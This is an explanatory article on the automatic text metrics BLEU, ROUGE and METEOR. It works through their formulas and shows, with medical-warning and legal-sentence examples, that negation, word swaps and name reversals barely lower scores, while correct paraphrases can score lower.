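# Why BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR miss small changes that alter the meaning of a text

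## What do BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count?

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are automatic metrics for computer-generated text, such as translations and summaries. Each compares the machine's text with one that a person wrote for the same purpose, and scores their shared wording between 0 and 1. Researchers designed BLEU and METEOR for machine translation and ROUGE for summarisation, and now apply all three to many other kinds of generated text. The scores take very little computation, but two texts can share most of their wording and still differ in meaning. Adding a "not" or swapping two names can make a sentence state the opposite of what it should, while nearly every word still matches. How much the score drops depends on what the metric counts.

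### A cheap substitute for human judges

In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and two IBM colleagues described a bottleneck in machine translation research. Developers changed their systems daily and needed to know whether each change had helped, but a human evaluation could take weeks or months and had to be repeated for new output. The researchers proposed collecting good human translations once and having a program measure how close each new machine translation came to them. They stated their assumption that a machine translation improves as it comes to resemble the work of a professional translator. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin made the same case for evaluating summaries automatically, since even a simple manual evaluation at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large comparison of summarisation systems, needed over 3,000 hours of work.

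In this kind of scoring the machine's text is the candidate and the human text is the reference. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, use a pair short enough to work through by hand:

- Reference: the president then spoke to the audience
- Candidate: the president spoke to the audience

Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference. All six do, so precision is 6/6. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate, here 6/7, because the candidate lacks "then". Both measures can also be calculated for n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. A unigram is one word and a bigram is two. The reference contains four of the candidate's five bigrams (all but "president spoke"), so bigram precision is 4/5. The reference has six bigrams in total, so bigram recall is 4/6.

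### BLEU: precision with a length penalty

A nonsense candidate can easily score high on plain precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the counts, so that each word counts at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

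BLEU computes clipped precision separately for unigrams, bigrams, trigrams and 4-grams. Papineni and colleagues treated unigrams as a check on adequacy, or how much of the intended meaning a translation conveys, and longer n-grams as a check on fluency. They wrote only that a translation with the same words as the references "tends to satisfy adequacy", and the calculation does not distinguish words that carry the meaning of the sentence from words that do not.

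BLEU then combines the four precisions, p1 to p4, by a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

c is the length of the candidate text and r is the length of the reference text. When a sentence has several references, r uses the one closest in length to the candidate. BLEU takes a geometric mean because precision shrinks roughly exponentially as the n-grams get longer. It needs the brevity penalty because a two-word candidate, "of the", can have perfect precision. BLEU doesn't use recall to guard against short candidates because it allows several references, and a good translation uses only one of their wordings. If three references read "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate with the best recall is "I always invariably perpetually do".

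For the president sentence, the four precisions are 6/6, 4/5, 2/4 and 1/3. Their geometric mean is 0.60, the brevity penalty for six words against seven is 0.85, and the BLEU score is their product, 0.51. Leaving out "then" hardly changes what the sentence says happened, but it lowers the score by about half. The word is missing from the middle of a short sentence, so half of the trigrams and two of the three 4-grams don't match the reference.

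A single sentence can also score zero on BLEU even when many of its words match the references. One poor translation in the BLEU paper, "It is to insure the troops forever hearing the activity guidebook that party direct", matches its references in 8 of 14 unigrams and 1 of 13 bigrams, but in no trigrams. That one zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so the sentence scores no better than a string of random words would.

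However, Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets rather than single sentences. The program adds up the clipped matches and the n-grams over the whole test set before dividing the first total by the second, and it pools the lengths c and r in the same way. This makes zeros very rare and gives any one sentence little influence on the result. In a footnote, they concede that scores for individual sentences will often vary from human judgement. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such accidents to cancel out when one compares systems over many sentences and several translators' styles.

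BLEU scores also look low to a newcomer, and they mean little unless the reader knows how many references were used. On a test set of about 500 sentences, a human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two.

### ROUGE: how much of the reference comes back

ROUGE turns the fraction round. For a single reference, ROUGE-N is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the reference, which makes it a measure of recall. ROUGE-1 uses unigrams and ROUGE-2 uses bigrams, so the president sentence gets 6/7, or 0.86, on ROUGE-1 and 4/6, or 0.67, on ROUGE-2. Where there are several references, the program scores the candidate against each one and takes the best result. (The software adds a resampling step so that it can score human summaries on the same footing.)

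ROUGE-L measures the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, so it needs no fixed n. In Lin's example, the candidate "police kill the gunman" and the reference "police killed the gunman" share the subsequence "police … the gunman", three words out of four, for a score of 0.75. In a summary of several sentences, the program compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the matching words. A reference sentence can therefore match words scattered over two or three candidate sentences.

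A reported ROUGE score may be recall or a combination of precision and recall. Lin defined ROUGE-L as an F-measure, a weighted combination of the two, but DUC weighted recall so heavily that precision dropped out of the formula. Recall alone favours long candidates, though this matters less when every system writes to the same target length, as the DUC systems did. Many users now work with F1, the evenly weighted version, 2PR/(P + R), and Hyperskill's *ROUGE*, a teaching page, presents the score as F1. On the president sentence, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.92 as F1 and 0.86 as recall, so a results table that lists only "ROUGE-1" is ambiguous.

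### METEOR: align the words, then look at their order

Banerjee and Lavie built METEOR to fix problems they saw in BLEU. They objected that BLEU does not measure recall, that zeros make its sentence scores meaningless, and that it does not match individual words in the candidate to words in the reference.

METEOR first builds an alignment, in which each word of the candidate pairs with at most one word of the reference. It starts by pairing only identical words. It then strips the endings from the leftover words, so that "computers" can pair with "computer". Finally, it uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, to pair synonyms. Two words count as synonyms if any sense of one shares a group with any sense of the other, even if the sentences use them in different senses. Banerjee and Lavie themselves call this a "poor-man's synonymy detection". If several alignments pair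 equally many words, the program picks the one with the fewest crossings between the lines that would connect paired words if one sentence were written above the other. Every pair counts the same, whichever stage found it.

From the alignment come unigram precision P and unigram recall R, and from these a mean that leans heavily towards recall:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

METEOR's weighted mean strongly favors recall. Perfect recall with a precision of one half gives 0.91, while perfect precision with a recall of one half gives 0.53. Superfluous words in the candidate therefore lower the score much less than missing words do.

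So far word order has played no part. To bring it in, METEOR groups the paired words into chunks, which are stretches that run side by side in both texts, and computes a penalty:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)^3

Score = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

The candidate about the president has six matched words in two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience". The penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)^3, or about 0.02. With P = 1 and R = 6/7, the mean is 0.87 and the final score is 0.85, compared with a BLEU score of 0.51 for the same pair. At worst, when no two matched words are neighbours in both texts, the penalty halves the score. For a whole test set, METEOR pools its counts much as BLEU does.

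Banerjee and Lavie chose the constants in these formulas by hand after some experiments, and planned to fit them to human ratings. Later versions of METEOR changed the constants, so recent software will generally give a different score from the 2005 formulas.

### What the designers offered as evidence

All three papers supported their metric by showing that it correlated with human scores. Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) note in *MetaDocEval* that researchers still typically judge metrics this way. System-level correlation compares the metric's average score for each translation or summarisation system with the human judges' average score. Segment-level correlation compares the metric's and judges' scores for each sentence or passage. A metric can correlate well at the system level and still be a poor guide to the quality of a particular sentence.

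Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU only at the system level. Their five "systems" were three commercial translation programs and two people, one of whom was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. Ten native English speakers and ten bilingual native Chinese speakers living in the United States rated translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). None was a professional translator. BLEU's correlation was 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings.

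These correlations are high, but they rest on only five data points. The human translators also scored far above the machines of 2002, so almost any measure that distinguished humans from machines would have correlated well. The higher correlation came from the judges who rated only readability and fluency. The bilingual judges, who could compare the English with the Chinese, could not reliably tell which of the two human translators was better, although BLEU gave one 0.19 and the other 0.26.

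Lin had far more data, from three years of DUC, but also compared system averages. The correlations below are for summaries of about 100 words, covering one document or several, scored against a single reference.

| | One document, 2001 | One document, 2002 | Several documents, 2001 | Several documents, 2002 | Several documents, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
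| ROUGE-2 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The weakest figures, 0.48 and 0.49, are below 0.53, Lin's threshold for statistical significance with that many systems. Dropping common words such as "the" before counting raised ROUGE-1's figure from 0.48 to 0.86 on the same data, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the settings. Lin suspected that the multi-document tasks had too few summaries, often about 30 per system.

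The DUC judges went through a human summary unit by unit and estimated how much of each unit the candidate summary covered. The candidate's score was the average over the units. This score is itself a kind of recall, and as Lin describes it, there is no deduction for false statements that the candidate adds. High agreement with it is therefore evidence that ROUGE tracks coverage, but not that ROUGE detects errors.

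Only Banerjee and Lavie set out to test single sentences. Across seven Chinese-to-English systems, METEOR's system-level correlation with human scores was 0.964, against 0.817 for BLEU. Unigram recall alone reached 0.941, so it accounted for most of METEOR's gain over BLEU. At the segment level, METEOR's correlation averaged 0.347 for Arabic-to-English and 0.331 for Chinese-to-English. Squaring those figures shows that METEOR accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in the human scores for Arabic and 11 per cent for Chinese. Some of the shortfall was due to noise in the judges' scores. Correcting for differences in how the judges used the scale raised the correlations to 0.403 and 0.365, which is still low.

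### The human side of the comparison

In the METEOR evaluation, human judges gave each sentence one mark from 1 to 5 for adequacy and another for fluency, and Banerjee and Lavie averaged the two. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning could therefore get 1 for adequacy, 5 for fluency and 3 overall. So "agreement with human judgement" can mean agreement with an average in which fluency offsets errors of meaning.

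Ratings of this sort are one of the older methods. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, writes that by 2010 most researchers who used human judges asked them either to rate texts on a numbered scale or to rank a set of texts, and that both methods were standard. The simplest ranking is a pairwise preference, where the judge picks the better of two texts. In 2015 the judges were mostly crowdworkers, recruited online and paid by the task. Reiter (2025), in *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, considers their ratings subjective and often careless, with a few well-run exceptions such as the human evaluations at WMT, the annual machine translation competition.

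In the better evaluations, people who know the subject now often mark each mistake in the text, and some schemes, such as Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), also have them grade its severity. Reiter considers the results less subjective. The method helps catch small changes of meaning because annotators who have to point at errors have to look for them. A judge who gives an overall mark can overlook a wrong dose or a missing "not" and rate the text as good.

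### Who still uses them

By 2010, reviewers expected BLEU in translation papers and ROUGE in summarisation papers. One senior researcher agreed with Reiter that the metrics did not mean much, but kept using them because they made it easy to publish papers and get grants.

BLEU has since become less common in machine translation papers, though most still use it. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026) analyses 3,334 papers on the main text-generation tasks, drawn from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 88.6% of the machine translation papers in 2020 and 61.8% in 2025. COMET, a learned metric (one that scores with a trained language model), appeared in 39.0% in 2025. In summarisation, ROUGE was still the most common metric, ahead of BERTScore, which is also a learned metric. Language models extracted this information from the papers.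 On a sample of 110 papers, they agreed with human readers about 75% of the time on whether a paper used automatic metrics at all, while two human readers agreed with each other 80% of the time. The percentages are therefore best read as good estimates.

In the same study, two annotators checked whether 50 of the papers stated which quality each metric was supposed to measure. The papers did so in 12% of cases for BLEU, 11% for ROUGE and none for METEOR. The qualities named for BLEU varied from paper to paper and included coherence, relevance and the retention of content.

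Medical researchers also use these metrics. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* scores machine-written accounts of hospital stays with BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, alongside reviews by physicians. It classes METEOR as a measure of similarity in meaning, which overstates what it measures, because METEOR looks up synonyms one word at a time. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies, found that only 20 reported any human assessment of the summaries, most often on between 2 and 50 documents.

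## How much does one wrong word cost?

Take this warning as the reference:

> Patients with severe kidney disease should avoid this medicine because even small doses can raise blood pressure to dangerous levels

The reference sentence has 20 words, all different, which keeps the counting simple. Each candidate below differs slightly from it. The scores assume a single reference and no smoothing. Some BLEU programs use smoothing so that a sentence without any matching 4-gram doesn't score zero. The METEOR scores use the 2005 formulas.

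### "Take" instead of "avoid"

Suppose the candidate has "should take this medicine" but is otherwise identical to the reference. Anyone with severe kidney disease who followed it would take a drug that could harm them. Nineteen of the candidate's 20 words still match, but every longer n-gram containing the wrong word also fails to match.

| Length | Total in candidate | No longer matching | Precision |
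|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 20 | "take" | 19/20 |
| 2 words | 19 | "should take", "take this" | 17/19 |
| 3 words | 18 | "disease should take", "should take this", "take this medicine" | 15/18 |
| 4 words | 17 | "kidney disease should take", "disease should take this", "should take this medicine", "take this medicine because" | 13/17 |

The two texts are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions:

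BLEU = (19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) = 0.858

ROUGE-1 is 19/20, or 0.95. ROUGE-L is also 0.95, because the 19 matching words are still in order, and ROUGE-2 is 17/19, or 0.895. Recall and F1 are the same because the texts are of equal length. In METEOR, precision and recall are both 0.95. The matched words form two chunks, one on each side of "take", so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/19)^3, or about 0.0006, and the score is 0.949.

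One wrong word can break at most n of a text's n-grams, however long the text is. Gravano, Ipeirotis and colleagues (2001), in *Using q-grams in a DBMS for Approximate String Processing*, apply the same rule to sequences of characters. They wanted to find database records despite typing errors, so that a search for "John Smith" would also find "Jonh Smith". Short sequences suit that task because a small edit leaves most of them intact, but in a medical warning a small edit may be the change a reader most needs to know about.

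How much a wrong word lowers BLEU also depends on its position. If "Doctors" replaces "Patients" at the start, the warning addresses the wrong people, but BLEU falls by 0.054, to 0.946, because the first word belongs to only one n-gram of each length. The drop is 0.142 for "take" in the middle.

### An added "not"

Adding "not" to make "should not avoid this medicine" also reverses the advice. The candidate now has 21 words, including all 20 words of the reference in the same order, so ROUGE-1 recall and ROUGE-L recall are both 20/20, a perfect 1.0.

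Adding a word cannot lower ROUGE-1 recall, which is the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. Even if the candidate also included advice to double the dose, its ROUGE-1 recall would still be 1.0. ROUGE-2 recall does fall slightly, to 18/19, but only because "not" separates "should" from "avoid".

The added word does lower precision, to 20/21, which brings the ROUGE-1 F1 score down to 0.976. The four BLEU precisions are 20/21, 18/20, 16/19 and 14/18, and the BLEU score is 0.866. This is slightly higher than the score for "take" because the same number of n-grams fail to match, but the longer candidate has one more n-gram of each length. METEOR, which weights recall much more heavily than precision, gives 0.995.

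Swapping the two sentences, so that the reference contains "not" and the candidate lacks it, lowers ROUGE-1 recall to 20/21, or 0.952. Omitting "not" therefore lowers recall as much as omitting any other word, and adding it doesn't lower recall at all.

A ROUGE score can depend on how the program splits words. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), a study of speech recognition in medical consultations, gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". A program that treats "isn't" as one word matches four of the five reference words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.8. A program that splits it into "is" and "n't" matches all five, for a recall of 1.0. Unsmoothed BLEU is zero either way because the two sentences share no 4-gram, but it would also be zero for a harmless change in the same place, such as "was" for "is".

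### Correct rewording can cost more

Another candidate replaces "disease" with "illness", "medicine" with "drug" and "doses" with "amounts". A patient would act on it in the same way as on the reference. The three new words are far enough apart that no n-gram contains two of them. Each breaks one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, so the precisions are 17/20, 13/19, 9/18 and 5/17. BLEU falls to 0.541, ROUGE-1 to 0.85 and ROUGE-2 to 0.684, all below the scores of the candidate that recommends the drug.

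The correct version's METEOR score depends on how many of the three pairs are in METEOR's synonym database. With none, it scores 0.844. With two, it scores 0.949, the same as the version with "take". It scores higher than that version only if the database lists all three pairs, which raises its score to almost exactly 1.

A single correction to the wrong sentence can also lower its scores. "Should take this medicine" is dangerous, and adding "not" corrects it, because "should not take" means "should avoid". But the reference contains neither "not" nor "take", so the corrected sentence has two unmatched words instead of one. BLEU drops from 0.858 to 0.814, ROUGE-1 F1 from 0.95 to 0.927 and METEOR from 0.949 to 0.945. ROUGE-1 recall doesn't change.

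A candidate with three wrong words can also get a higher BLEU score than a correct paraphrase that changes three words. If the candidate claims that small doses can "lower body temperature to dangerous levels", BLEU is 0.748, compared with 0.541 for the correct paraphrase. The three wrong words are adjacent, so many of the n-grams they break contain more than one of them, and fewer n-grams are broken in total. ROUGE-1 is 0.85 for both.

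The effect is starker in short sentences. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares the reference "The weather is cold today" with "It is freezing today", which scores 0.4 on ROUGE-1 and zero on ROUGE-2. Calculated the same way, "The weather is hot today" scores 0.8 and 0.5.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn point out in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that replacing one unmatched word with another doesn't change the BLEU score. In one machine translation they discuss, "when" and "taken" occur in none of the references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would leave the score the same. BLEU therefore does not distinguish a near miss from an absurd word. Our warning would score 0.858 whether "avoid" were replaced with "take", "purple" or a good synonym.

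They also compare two translations of a news sentence about an Iranian official, Kharazi, who was boycotting a conference. One garbled the boycott into Kharazi's "statements to the conference". It matched 27 single words and ten 4-grams. The other correctly said that Kharazi "will not attend", but got no credit for this wording or for "interfering" where the reference had "meddling". It matched 24 single words and twelve 4-grams. The two translations overlap with the reference about equally, but the two human judges gave the garbled one 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy, and the correct one 5 and 4.

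In specialist writing, two descriptions of the same finding may share no words. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) gives the example of "blunted costophrenic angle" and "trace pleural effusion". The first is what a radiologist sees at the corner of the lung, and the second is the small amount of fluid that causes it. Across the seven models tested in the paper, BLEU for the findings sections of generated reports never exceeded 0.024, and ROUGE-L ranged from 0.07 to 0.19. Some of those reports may have been wrong rather than just worded differently, and the scores don't show which.

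### Longer texts dilute the error

In a text of N different words, one wrong word with at least three words on either side leaves these precisions:

(N − 1)/N, (N − 3)/(N − 1), (N − 5)/(N − 2) and (N − 7)/(N − 3)

When they are multiplied together, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

BLEU = [(N − 5)(N − 7) / (N(N − 2))]^(1/4)

| Words in the text | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.658 | 0.900 |
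| 20 | 0.858 | 0.950 |
| 50 | 0.948 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| 500 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

In a long text of N words, one wrong word lowers BLEU by roughly 2.5/N, because it breaks one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, an average of 2.5. It lowers ROUGE-1 by exactly 1/N. An instruction to take the wrong drug therefore lowers the score less in a 500-word discharge letter than in a shorter one, even though the danger to the patient is the same.

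BLEU dilutes the error further by pooling over a test set. Suppose a system writes 1,000 warnings of 20 words each, and its only errors are 100 warnings that say "take" instead of "avoid". One warning in ten is dangerous, but the pooled BLEU score is 0.986 and average ROUGE-1 is 0.995. If only one warning is reversed, BLEU is 0.9999.

Ordinary variation between texts can hide changes of this size. Papineni and colleagues split their test set into blocks of 25 sentences, and the standard deviation of BLEU between blocks was between 0.017 and 0.039, depending on the system. One reversed warning in an otherwise perfect block would lower BLEU by about 0.006.

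Length also complicates the best direct evidence that dangerous errors outscore harmless rewording. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, had a language model rewrite chest X-ray reports so that each version contained either a clinically significant change or an insignificant one. Experienced clinicians checked all 400 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

| | Significant error | Insignificant change |
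|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.785 | 0.419 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.879 | 0.660 |
| METEOR | 0.894 | 0.702 |

The reports with dangerous errors scored higher on all three metrics. However, Li and colleagues kept plenty of surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors and cut it down in the others, sometimes to just the changed phrase, so that harmless changes couldn't score well just because the rest of the report was identical. Given the formula above, that choice alone would create a gap between the two columns, so the size of the gap isn't very informative. The left column is informative by itself. Pairs with errors of size or distance, such as a 3-cm mass that becomes 8 cm, averaged 0.916 on BLEU, about what the formula gives for one wrong word in 32.

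In a smaller test in the same paper, Li and colleagues took four reports and wrote versions of each at five levels of severity. Every metric they tested gave higher scores to the third level (a single significant error, such as naming the wrong lobes of the lung) than to the second (slight inaccuracies of no clinical importance). They attribute this to the harmless versions often changing more of the wording, while the significant errors were confined to a few words. Four reports is a very small sample, but the scores moved in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

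### Every word weighs the same

This happens because an overlap metric gives each word the same weight, however much the meaning depends on it. Misspelling "medicine" as "medecine" in the warning gives scores of 0.858 on BLEU, 0.95 on ROUGE-1 and 0.949 on METEOR, the same as for "take".

Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*, a guide for users of its translation service, warns that leaving out an "a" lowers the score as much as writing "ESA" for "NASA". This is nearly right, because a dropped word triggers the brevity penalty but breaks fewer n-grams than a substituted one, and the two effects almost balance. Dropping "even" from the warning, which does no harm to its meaning, gives a BLEU score of 0.861.

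Researchers noticed the problem early. Babych and Hartley (2004), in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, objected that BLEU has no model of which words matter. They tried giving each word a weight known as tf.idf, from search engines:

weight = (1 + log tf) × log(N / df)

Here tf is how often the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection and df is the number of texts that contain the word. In the collection of 100 French news texts translated into English, a word that occurs once in a single text gets a weight of 4.6. In one sentence, two systems matched the same number of words, so both had a plain recall of 0.65. Weighted recall was 0.53 for the system that matched "heads" and "confrontation", and 0.42 for the one that matched "case" and "had" instead.

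Across four translation systems, weighted recall correlated with human adequacy scores at 0.84 or 0.87, depending on which human translation served as the reference, while BLEU correlated at 0.59. With only four systems, none of these correlations is statistically significant, so the result is suggestive at most.

Weighting words by rarity makes the problem worse for negation, however. "Not" appears in very many texts, and if it appeared in all 100, its weight would be log(100/100), which is zero. Such a metric would give "kidney" more weight than "avoid", and "not" hardly any.

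Denkowski and Lavie (2011), in *Meteor 1.3*, point out that two translations may differ by a single word, which could be the main verb or a determiner such as "the", and that earlier versions of METEOR treated both alike. Their new version puts every word that accounts for at least one in a thousand words in a large text collection on a list of function words. For English, the version tuned to human rankings gives other words three times the weight of those on the list. "Not" is easily common enough to qualify, so a wrong "not" would count a third as much as a wrong "medicine". The extra weight on content words also increases the penalty for any correct synonym that METEOR fails to recognise.

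The effect of a wrong word depends on the sentence and on what the reader will do with it. Word frequency is therefore a poor guide to that effect, although it is a reasonable guide to what a text is about.

### Isn't 0.86 a visible drop?

One could object that the metric did notice. An identical text scores 1 and the reversed warning scores 0.858, and a fall of 0.14 is hardly invisible. In a test where everything else stays fixed, that is true. But the size of the fall reflects how many n-grams broke, and not how much meaning was lost. Here are the changes to the middle of the warning, in order of their BLEU scores:

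| Change | Advice to the patient | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" added before "avoid" | reversed | 0.866 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| "even" left out | same | 0.861 | 0.95 | 0.954 |
| "take" for "avoid" | reversed | 0.858 | 0.95 | 0.949 |
| "medecine" for "medicine" | same | 0.858 | 0.95 | 0.949 |
| "not take" for "avoid" | same | 0.814 | 0.95 | 0.945 |
| "lower body temperature" for "raise blood pressure" | same, for a false reason | 0.748 | 0.85 | 0.849 |
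| "illness", "drug" and "amounts" | same | 0.541 | 0.85 | 0.844 to 1.00 |

Only a BLEU threshold above 0.866 would reject both reversed warnings, and it would also reject every other candidate in the table.

Candidates also normally score below 1 before any serious error, since even good human translations differ in wording from the reference. These harmless differences leave fewer matching n-grams for a serious error to break. If the version with "illness", "drug" and "amounts" also says "take" for "avoid", BLEU falls from 0.541 to 0.496. That is a drop of 0.045, compared with 0.142 when the rest of the sentence matched the reference, because all four 4-grams containing "avoid" were already broken.

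Google Cloud's rough guide to BLEU describes any score above 0.60 as "quality often better than human", so someone looking up 0.858 would not be alarmed either. The guide is meant for whole test sets, so the label would strictly apply to the test set in which one warning in ten was reversed, not to the single warning.

Ellis and colleagues scored 278 faulty transcriptions of what patients had said to a doctor or an automated caller, which allows a check on whether bigger drops in score tend to mean more harm. Two clinicians had graded how much the errors in each transcription would change their understanding of the patient's condition. The transcriptions averaged about one word error for every two words spoken, so these were not single slips, and the scores could vary widely. Yet BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR separated the harmless transcriptions from the seriously misleading ones less well than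 any other family of metrics in the study, and their scores overlapped heavily across the clinicians' grades.

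## What happens when the words are right but the order is wrong?

A wrong word at least fails to match the reference. A candidate can also contain exactly the right words in an order that changes what they mean. Take this news sentence as the reference:

> Judges ruled on Monday that Acme had secretly copied the patented engine design which rival Borealis developed nine years earlier

If the candidate swaps the two company names, the victim of the copying becomes the culprit. Like the kidney warning, the sentence has 20 words and repeats none of them. The scores are again for a single reference, no smoothing and the 2005 version of METEOR.

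### Counting single words ignores their order

ROUGE-1 treats each text as a bag of words, which is a list of its words and how often each occurs. It counts the words that the two bags share, so word order doesn't affect the score. All 20 words of the swapped sentence match, so recall and precision are both 20/20. F1 is therefore also 1.0, whereas it fell slightly when "not" was added. The 20 words can be arranged in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18, and every one scores 1.0.

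BLEU-1, a version of BLEU that uses only unigrams, also ignores word order. The swapped sentence scores 1.0 on BLEU-1 and 0.889 on BLEU-2, which also uses bigrams. Researchers still report BLEU-1. *MemPrivacy* (2026), a study of how AI agents can remember personal details without exposing them, scores the agents' answers with BLEU-1, BLEU-2, METEOR and ROUGE-L.

### What the other scores recover

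The remaining metrics all drop when the names change places, by very different amounts.

- **ROUGE-2:** Each name belongs to two bigrams, so the swap breaks four: "that Acme", "Acme had", "rival Borealis" and "Borealis developed". The other 15 of 19 still match, for a score of 0.789.
- **BLEU:** The swap also breaks six of the 18 trigrams and eight of the 17 4-grams. BLEU is (20/20 × 15/19 × 12/18 × 9/17)^(1/4) = 0.727.
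- **ROUGE-L:** The longest common subsequence contains every word except the two names. Including either name would mean giving up all the words between them. The score is 18/20, or 0.90.
- **METEOR:** Precision and recall are both 1. The matched words form five chunks: the two names, the words between them, and the words on either side. The score is 1 − 0.5 × (5/20)^3 = 0.992.

BLEU falls furthest, by 0.273, nearly twice the drop for "take" in the kidney warning. But its score would fall to 0.708 if the candidate instead named two companies unrelated to the case. BLEU therefore scores the swap much like two unrelated wrong words, and only unigram precision differs between the two cases.

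METEOR falls least, although it is the only one of these metrics with a separate penalty for word order, because the penalty formula cubes a fraction. If the sentence were cut into ten two-word pieces and shuffled so that no piece kept its old neighbours, the result would be gibberish, but the penalty would be only 0.5 × (10/20)^3, or 0.0625, and the score would still be 0.94. Banerjee and Lavie's formula reaches its maximum penalty only when every pair of neighbours is separated, for instance by writing the whole sentence backwards. The score is then 0.5.

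METEOR penalizes a single swap heavily in a very short sentence, but barely in a longer text. *Automatic Evaluation of Translation Quality for Distant Language Pairs* (Isozaki, Hirao and colleagues, 2010) reports that a well-known web translator turned the Japanese for "Mary killed John" into "John killed Mary". The three matched words form three chunks, so METEOR gives 0.5. In a 100-word text, a swap like that of Acme and Borealis makes only five chunks, and METEOR gives 0.9999.

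ROUGE-L was meant to handle word order better than ROUGE-2. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-L gives "police kill the gunman" 0.75 and the reversed "the gunman kill police" only 0.5, while ROUGE-2 scores them equally because each shares one bigram with the reference. Lin also points out a weakness of ROUGE-L, which gives "the gunman police killed" only 0.5 because it counts either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

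Lin's alternative, ROUGE-S, counts every pair of words that appear in the same order in both texts, whatever the gap between them. It gives the three candidates 0.5, 0.167 and 0.333, a more sensible ranking. But it scores the sentence with the two companies swapped at 0.90, the same as ROUGE-L, because the swap reverses 19 of the sentence's 190 word pairs.

### Harmless reordering can cost more

English often allows a phrase to move without any change of meaning. All the candidates below use the same 20 words as the reference.

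| Change | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of the sentence put first | nonsense | 1.00 | 0.947 | 0.50 | 0.9995 | 0.913 |
| "On Monday judges ruled" | same | 1.00 | 0.895 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.854 |
| "secretly had copied" | same | 1.00 | 0.842 | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| Company names swapped | reversed | 1.00 | 0.789 | 0.90 | 0.992 | 0.727 |
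| "On Monday judges ruled" and "secretly had copied" | same | 1.00 | 0.737 | 0.85 | 0.987 | 0.682 |
| Whole sentence backwards | nonsense | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0 |

BLEU scores the candidate with swapped names below either candidate with a single harmless change. But a candidate with both harmless changes, which is still accurate, scores below the swapped one on all four metrics that respond to order. ROUGE-L gives the swapped candidate the same score as "On Monday judges ruled".

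The candidate in the top row begins "patented engine design which rival" and ends "had secretly copied the", yet it has the best BLEU score in the table. Moving one long block breaks only one bigram, two trigrams and three 4-grams, however far the block moves. Swapping "had" and "secretly" breaks three bigrams, four trigrams and five 4-grams. *A Survey of Word Reordering in Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) discusses a similar example from Birch and colleagues, in which BLEU and METEOR rate two swapped neighbouring words as worse than two swapped halves of a sentence. ROUGE-L ranks these two changes correctly, with 0.95 for the swapped words and 0.50 for the swapped halves.

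### Pieces that can move for free

In their 2006 paper, Callison-Burch and colleagues argued more generally that one can cut a candidate sentence wherever a bigram fails to match and rearrange the pieces without losing any BLEU matches. BLEU responds to word order only through its longer n-grams, and an n-gram can match only if every bigram inside it matches. Cutting at a failed bigram therefore breaks only n-grams that already didn't match.

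A sentence of k words has k − 1 bigrams. If b of them match, the remaining k − 1 − b are places to cut, which leaves k − b pieces. These can stand in

(k − b)!

different orders, each with at least as many matching n-grams as the original. Some orders will create new matches by accident and so score higher.

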